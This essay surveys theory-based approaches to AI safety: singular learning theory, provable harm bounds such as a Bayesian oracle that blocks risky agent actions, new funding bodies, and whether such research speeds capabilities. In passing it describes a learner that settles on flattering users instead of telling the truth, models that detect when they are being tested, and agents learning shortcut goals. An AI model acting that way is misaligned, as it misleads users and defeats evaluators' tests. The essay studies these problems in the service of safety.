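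A Bayesian learner starts by giving every parameter setting some weight, then increases the weight of the settings that predict the data well. After n examples, the settings that still matter in any region are those with a loss within about 1/n of the region's best. Their share of the space is about (1/n)^λ. Combining this with how well they fit the data gives the region a total weight of roughly e^(−F), where

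F = nL + λ ln n

and L is the loss per example at the best point in the region. By analogy with physics, theorists call F the free energy. The learner favours the region where it is lowest.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.098 and a λ of 50:

| Examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
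| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,441 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 10,376 | Simple |
| 282,400 | 28,303 | 28,303 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 100,069 | 98,691 | Complex |

The complex solution's lower loss reduces F by 0.002 per example, but its greater complexity adds 45 ln n. These terms are equal at about 280,000 examples. The switch between solutions is abrupt because each solution's weight depends exponentially on F. If the losses stay fixed, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it over about 5,000 examples.

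Suppose the simple solution is to tell people what they want to hear, and the complex one is to tell them the truth. A Bayesian learner with 100,000 examples would flatter its users. If a developer could find both solutions and measure their coefficients in advance, she could use the formula to calculate how much more data she needed, but not to identify which solution was honest. Levine makes the more general point that nothing in the theory ensures that the chosen solution is the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that looks the same on the training data.

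### Does real training follow the formula?

Engineers train networks with gradient descent or one of its variants, not Bayesian sampling. These methods follow a single path through the parameters. Hoogland acknowledges that modelling this as Bayesian learning leaves a gap, and his group derives predictions from the idealised theory and checks them on real networks.

Some evidence suggests that the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning is small. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation between the functions that gradient descent learns and those that a Bayesian learner would favour. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue in *Almost Bayesian* that if gradient descent settles into a steady state, that state resembles a Bayesian distribution modified to account for how easily training can reach each region of parameter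 space.

These arguments depend on conditions that large training runs may not meet. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists several conditions for a standard version of the argument, including small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise that changes slowly as the parameters move. Developers of large language models use Adam or Muon instead of plain gradient descent, and they train on most of the data only once, so training probably stops well before any steady state.

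Critics on LessWrong have raised other problems:

- *My impression of singular learning theory* accepts that gradient descent may favour broad valleys. But it finds no mechanism that would attract training to the unusual points where many valleys meet, which is the part specific to this theory.
- *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that the formula becomes exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity. With finite data, the errors could be very large in a network with many parameters.
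- *My criticism of singular learning theory* constructs a model that learns polynomials, in which a low λ doesn't match what anyone would consider a simple function.

In the discussion of that last post, a defender of the theory largely agreed with its main point. The theory shows how a model with more parameters than examples could generalise, but it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. The defender thought the theory's value lay in understanding sudden changes during training, and the critic readily agreed.

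Experiments on small networks support that more limited use. Levine describes how a small network's estimated λ jumps during training as new internal structure forms. Hoogland's group also measured how the parts of a small language model respond to slight changes in the data, and these measurements distinguished the parts that continue repeated patterns from the rest of the network.

Larger models are harder to study. To estimate λ, researchers shift the trained parameters at random many times and record how much the loss rises. For related measurements on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports using up to 40 high-end chips at once, with runs lasting up to five days.

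The most careful test so far is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), which studied how the model Pythia-1B closes nested brackets in the right order. Ji, Wang and Sun disabled parts of the model, measured the effect, and identified 26 of its 144 components as the circuit for this task. They then estimated λ separately for every component. The ranking by λ agreed fairly well with the ranking by how much damage disabling each component did, with a correlation of 0.64.

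The correlation fell to 0.16 when the brackets came from natural text. They also found that the usual method of estimating λ moves each weight by several times its typical size, enough to change what the model does. When they kept the shifts small enough to preserve the model's predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and in one typical setting the next correction was about 0.03% of it. Researchers have used curvature to measure the importance of parameters for decades, so the newer theory added very little in this test.

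A safety guarantee would also have to cover unfamiliar conditions. Hoogland proposes to start with small changes in the data, calculate how the model's behaviour responds, and add higher-order corrections for larger changes. This could work when behaviour changes gradually. Safety researchers worry most about sudden changes, such as the switch near 280,000 examples, and the method is less promising for those.

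Levine poses an open problem that shows the limits of current theory. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Levine reduces the game to one dimension, moves the coin in a small share of the training episodes, and asks how likely a small network is to learn the wrong rule. Theorists can answer this for linear models and, under some conditions, for infinitely wide networks. The problem remains open for ordinary networks, even those with only two hidden units.

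### Proving limits on harm directly

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is to define what an agent should achieve and find algorithms that provably achieve it. The usual regret bounds in reinforcement learning assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything, but in the real world some mistakes are permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses this problem by letting the agent hand some decisions to an advisor, who could be a person. The agent acts alone only when it has learned enough to consider an action safe, and Kosoy proved that its regret stays low.

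The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and that one of the hypotheses is true. It also assumes that the advisor never makes a permanent mistake and sometimes takes the best action. In later work on "infra-Bayesianism", Kosoy and Alexander Appel relaxed the requirement that one hypothesis describe the world exactly. Each hypothesis can be a set of possibilities, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. This is more realistic for an agent in a complicated world, but nobody trains large models this way.

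Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a safety check in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Before an AI system acts, a separate Bayesian learner estimates the probability of harm under many theories of the world and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The check works regardless of how the AI system was trained.

The bound uses the fact that evidence seldom turns a Bayesian learner strongly against the truth. If the learner initially gives the true theory a probability of p, there is a chance of at least 1 − δ that this probability will never fall below δp. The learner's overall estimate of harm averages over all the theories, so it must be at least δp times the harm that the true theory predicts. Therefore

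true probability of harm ≤ overall estimate / (δp)

Suppose the true theory starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and δ is 1%. To guarantee that an action has less than a 1% chance of causing harm, the overall estimate has to be below one in 10 million, which is so strict that it might block nearly every action. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version based on the most pessimistic of the plausible theories, and it can be less strict.

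The theorem assumes that the true theory is among those considered, that harm has been defined, and that the learner does the Bayesian calculations correctly. Exact calculations are infeasible for anything as complicated as the real world, so in practice a neural network would have to approximate them. Someone would then have to bound that network's errors on unfamiliar and possibly hostile inputs, which is the problem the check was meant to solve.

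### The Alignment Project and Resolution

Governments and philanthropists have started to fund this kind of theory on a larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that has awarded 60 grants from a total of £27 million. In June 2026, members of the institute's alignment team joined with Timaeus to found a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*), which changed its name to Resolution two weeks later (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

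Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads research at the new organisation, which plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its first funding is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and how much computing power it needs.

In its launch post, Resolution describes a portfolio of projects that could all fail. It notes that asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and it doesn't aim to prove any for neural networks. It wants theorems about training methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. The theorems would hold if the training process met certain assumptions. Researchers would then try to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, even if it never fully meets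 them.

A debate method might develop the way PPO did. Engineers kept PPO's small steps but dropped the conditions of the theorem behind them, and they got a very useful algorithm with no guarantee. A debate method without a guarantee could still make models safer, but its users would have to rely on tests to find out how much safer. Resolution was founded because its researchers want something better than tests.

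They also hope that different theories will fill each other's gaps. For example, developers might use singular learning theory to decide when in training to intervene, and research on debate to decide what behaviour to reward. The plan is sensible, but no one has yet combined two partial theories into a guarantee for a large model.

### What if AI can prove the theorems?

Resolution's plans depend heavily on automation. Its founders point out that AI systems can now run experiments and do research-level mathematics, citing the AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. AI has also begun to contribute to safety theory. In July 2026 Levine had one model write about 200 pages of open problems overnight and asked another to check them. The second model found a gap in Andrew Critch's published proof about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code.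 Critch corrected the theorem, and other researchers have proved a version of it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Theorists who know what they want to prove will increasingly be able to get it proved. This should help most where researchers already have the right definition and need only a sharper proof, as with differentially private training.

In other cases, proofs were not the bottleneck. Vacuous generalisation bounds had valid proofs, and engineers kept using Adam after its proof turned out to be wrong. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't confirm that a real model meets them, or that the theorem's definition of harm covers the harms people care about. Levine imagines a proof tool that correctly proves a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind. In a safety theorem, such a mistake could be hard to notice and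 very harmful.

Resolution's founders agree that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they think current models are worse at this than the best human researchers. AI could still speed up the process. A theorist who proposes a definition of honesty could ask a model to look for a system that satisfies the definition and still misleads people. If the model finds one within an hour, she avoids spending months on the wrong theorem. If it finds nothing, she has some evidence for the definition, but she can't prove that it captures what people mean by honesty.

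### Did thermodynamics make boilers safer?

Hoogland uses the history of steam engines to support the case for theory. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet in Norwich, killing ten people by his account. A parliamentary committee investigated and recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Hoogland compares these measures with today's guardrails and tests of AI models. He credits thermodynamics and later physics with the deeper understanding that followed, including knowledge of when mechanical systems suddenly break. Simon and colleagues also mention steam engines, but only to show that a technology can come before its science.

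The committee didn't need thermodynamics for its advice. Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, and Clausius and Thomson worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. The theory was mainly about getting more work from heat. An ideal engine turns at most a share 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. With the cold side at 30°C, the limit is about 19% for steam at 100°C and 33% for steam at 180°C. The theory therefore gave engineers a good reason to use hotter steam, which made boilers more dangerous because steam in a boiler at 180°C is at about ten times atmospheric pressure.

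The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness. Engineers can use this formula and the strength of the metal to decide how thick to make the plates, but a sound design can still fail because of corrosion, a bad rivet or a jammed valve.

The historian John Burke studied the American response to boiler explosions in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments to find out why boilers exploded, and the government paid part of the cost. The institute discredited a popular theory that boilers filled with explosive hydrogen, and it measured how iron weakens as it gets hotter. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which required pressure tests, inspections and licensed engineers on passenger steamboats. Burke credits the 1852 law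 with a large fall in deaths.

The law did not cover boilers on land, which kept exploding long after physicists understood heat. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then adopted detailed rules for boilers, and American mechanical engineers published a national code in 1915. Most of the improvement in safety seems to have come from inspection, better materials and codes. Science helped too, but mainly through experiments on how boilers fail. Thermodynamics probably helped less, with tasks such as calculating how much steam a safety valve had to release.

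The analogy therefore supports testing and standards more than it supports a general theory of learning. But boiler inspectors could test a boiler well above its working pressure, and one that survived would very probably survive at its working pressure, at least until the metal deteriorated. AI developers have no test that they know to be harsher than all the conditions a model will face in use, and some models can detect when they are being tested. AI developers may therefore need theory more than boiler makers did, but it would have to be a theory of how particular models fail.

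## Does this research speed up AI capabilities more than it helps safety?

A theory of how models learn would help people prevent failures, but it would also help people build stronger models. When work meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable, safety researchers call this side effect a capabilities externality. They disagree about how large the effect is for deep learning science and whether it is a good reason to avoid some of the research.

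### Why capabilities may benefit first

An engineer who reads about a new result on training can often test within hours whether it lowers the loss, but testing whether it makes a model more honest takes longer. So when a result could help with both, the capabilities use will probably come first, and competition gives developers a strong reason to look for it.

It may also be hard to develop this research's uses for safety separately from its uses for capabilities. Hoogland, of the singular learning theory group Timaeus, argued in 2025 that the methods for aligning models (making them behave as intended) are essentially the same as those for making them more capable. Developers train networks the same way for both purposes and mainly change the data. His group hopes to work backwards from the algorithm a model should learn to the data that would teach it. If this succeeds, a developer could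 use it to teach a model chemistry as easily as honesty.

Interpretability has already given engineers ideas for new designs. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier in a text and the model reads "Marie" again, an induction head finds what followed "Marie" last time and raises the probability of "Curie". Later that year, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this kind of pattern to test state space models, which process long texts with less computation than transformers do. Existing state space models did badly, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, that could pass the tests. H3 came close to a transformer at predicting ordinary text. Its successor, Hyena, matched transformers of similar size with about 20% less training compute.

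The interpretability work probably saved them some time but may not have been essential. Researchers had been using similar recall tests since at least 2016, and anyone trying to replace attention had a reason to find out what it was good at. H3 and Hyena didn't replace the transformer, although several companies have since released models that combine attention with Mamba, a later design in the same family.

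### How much speed has theory added?

Advocates of "pragmatic AI safety", an approach that favours experiments and engineering, doubt that mathematical theory speeds up AI capabilities much. They point out that such theory has largely failed to advance deep learning, and that far more people work on capabilities than on safety. On this view, a few more theorists would make little difference to the pace of AI.

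The same evidence also weakens the case for funding theory for the sake of safety. If theorists have rarely managed to improve deep networks, there is less reason to expect them to make the networks safe. The advocates accept this implication and recommend engineering for safety too. One critic replied that theory shaped machine learning for decades, until researchers left it for methods that performed better. A field that cared more about safety might accept weaker systems in exchange for theoretical control.

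I think... 

the two cases differ in one important respect, which is how easily experiments can replace theory. Engineers who want a lower loss can keep trying things until one works. Experiments are a poor substitute when the aim is to rule out a failure too rare to show up in tests, or to limit what a model reveals about one person. Differentially private training is an example, but its theorem doesn't explain what the network learns, so it is better evidence for funding work on guarantees than for funding a general science of deep learning.

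There is now some direct evidence on which ideas made AI more efficient. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of language modelling performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular changes. They removed improvements from small models one at a time, measured how much extra compute the models then needed, and extrapolated to the scale of 2023. They accounted for a factor of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the shares in the table are based on their logarithms.

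| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |

Engineers working on translation developed the transformer, and the Chinchilla balance came mostly from measurement. Improvements that arguably owe more to theory, such as better optimisers, fall in the last row. Small gains also overlap. In the small-model tests, multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7×, but the changes together saved only 7.9×.

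These figures probably understate theory's contribution somewhat. Gundlach and colleagues note that some changes save little compute but make training more stable. They also didn't test rules like μP, which save engineers from tuning large models. Their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to much larger models requires a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, and argues that much of the progress may have come from better data.

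If data matters that much, past experience may be a poor guide to the effect of future theory. Researchers like Hoogland want to know how data determines what a model learns, and an answer would be more useful to developers than another small improvement to an optimiser.

A theory of scaling could be valuable to them too. For their transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found that the avoidable loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.093. Suppose a theorist found a way to change the exponent to −0.1 without making small models worse. After a millionfold increase in compute, the new model would match an old one trained with about 2.8 times as much compute. That is a bigger saving than everything in the table's last row. Such a change would be easy to miss in experiments, because it would make little difference to small models.

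### The case for taking the risk

Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who set out Timaeus's research agenda, acknowledged in a LessWrong discussion that understanding scaling laws might let engineers improve their exponents, or produce the abilities of large models in smaller ones. He argued for going ahead because we seem to know enough to build general AI but not enough to align it, so we have to take some risks.

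He thought the research would probably do more harm than good if engineering alone would stall before producing general AI, because theory could then supply what was missing. He argued that theory adds less danger if engineering will produce general AI without it. Progress since then makes this look more likely, which strengthens his case.

But theory can still do harm by bringing dangerous systems forward, even if engineers would eventually have found the same results themselves. The research is worth doing only if it helps safety researchers more than it shortens the time they have. A result would be worth having if it saved them a year of work and brought such systems forward by a month, but not if those figures were reversed. Murfet's argument also assumes that the theory will help with alignment, and singular learning theory has not yet been shown to do so for a large model.

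### Do safety scores measure safety?

Funders could judge these trades more easily if they could measure safety progress separately from capabilities progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing benchmarks allow this. They combined scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

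| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI | Reasoning about deliberately tricky sentences | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers people prefer | 0.62 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

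About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench, which people often treated as a measure of alignment, behaved much like another capability test. A developer could raise its score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

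The choice of formula can have the same effect. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence gets 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% gets 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores much better because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues recommend a measure that leaves accuracy out.

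They also want the creators of new safety benchmarks to report how closely scores correlate with capability. That would help funders, but it wouldn't settle whether a particular project is worth funding, because the correlations are calculated across finished models and don't show how any one piece of research affected them. A high correlation can be good news, since it suggests that the problem the benchmark measures will shrink as models improve. The case for dedicated safety funding is strongest where the correlation is low or negative, as it is for resistance to jailbreaks.

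Ren and colleagues found that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability. This is a warning for theorists, who usually have to predict the uses of their work years before anyone can measure them.

### What changes when AI does the research?

AI systems now do a growing share of the work of improving AI. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (reported in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

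The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, because a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments.

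Either way, doubling the pace takes far more than twice the labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.) Models improve through better software and larger training runs, so if only software speeds up, it has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates that the required increase in labour is currently perhaps tenfold.

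One more human theorist speeds up progress less as AI adds to research labour. In a model that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a published insight is worth ten extra researchers to a company with 1,000, it speeds up software progress by about 0.5%. If AI has already multiplied the company's labour by ten, the same insight adds only about 0.05%.

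Theory that reduces the need for experiments is different, because AI has made labour plentiful but not computing power. In the same model, a theory that halved the compute needed for each experiment would speed up software progress by 37%, however much labour the company had. Rules like μP and scaling laws are of this type. So the kind of theory that has helped capabilities most could become more valuable to developers, although AI may also discover more of it without human help.

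Developers can probably use new theory faster as well. *Turning compute into intelligence*, by Air Street Press, describes Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, which works out how to turn compute into smarter models. A team like that can hand a new paper to AI agents and have them test its main idea the same day. Safety teams can do this too, but only when they have a reliable measure of the failure they want to fix.

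The faster pace is a particular problem for long-term safety research. Resolution plans to reach its full size in about two years. If capabilities keep improving at twice the old rate, those two years will bring as much progress as four years used to.

### What funders and researchers can do

Researchers can choose questions according to who is likely to use the answers. One advocate of deep learning science as safety research thinks the field helps alignment more than capabilities overall, but says some questions, for example how Adam differs from plain gradient descent, have little bearing on alignment. A funder could favour work on predicting which bad behaviours fine-tuning will cause, or on tighter accounting of privacy loss in private training, over work on learning rates. Researchers could also report how a method affects both ordinary performance and safety.

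Selective funders will sometimes guess wrong. Few people, for example, would have classed research on induction heads as research on new architectures. A strict rule would also exclude the most basic questions, such as why networks generalise at all, because almost anyone could use the answers, yet safety may depend most on these questions.

Another option is to delay or restrict publication. When Timaeus launched in 2023, its founders acknowledged that progress in their field could speed up capabilities, and promised to set up procedures to manage the risk. A reader worried that publishing by default was dangerous, because interpretability might help people build very powerful systems long before anyone knew how to direct them. Timaeus replied that it decided project by project whether to publish, and that it judged its current projects to pose no significant risk.

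That policy is reasonable, but it relies on researchers to judge their own work, and they have a career incentive to publish. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The error in Adam's proof survived for years in one of the field's most widely read papers, and an unpublished proof would have had far fewer readers. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check, as METR's assessment shows. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster, but they also prevent readers from checking most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

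Who sees the restricted work also matters. A safety group that shares a result only with the leading AI companies gives it to the organisations best able to use it for capabilities, but if the group shares it with nobody, no one can use it to make a model safer. Delaying release helps only until someone else makes the same discovery, which will probably happen sooner as AI does more of the research.

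Researchers can also accept the risk and publish openly. This gets them the most criticism and the most help, and it lets academics and smaller safety groups use the results. Timaeus made a related argument for recruiting more scientists. It thought that many would become interested in alignment anyway, so the open questions were when they would start to contribute and what they would work on. But nobody can take back a published result that turns out to help capabilities more than safety. Open publication is easiest to defend for results that developers could soon find by experiment, since secrecy would gain little time. It is hardest to defend for results such as a method of improving scaling exponents, which experiments on small models could easily miss.
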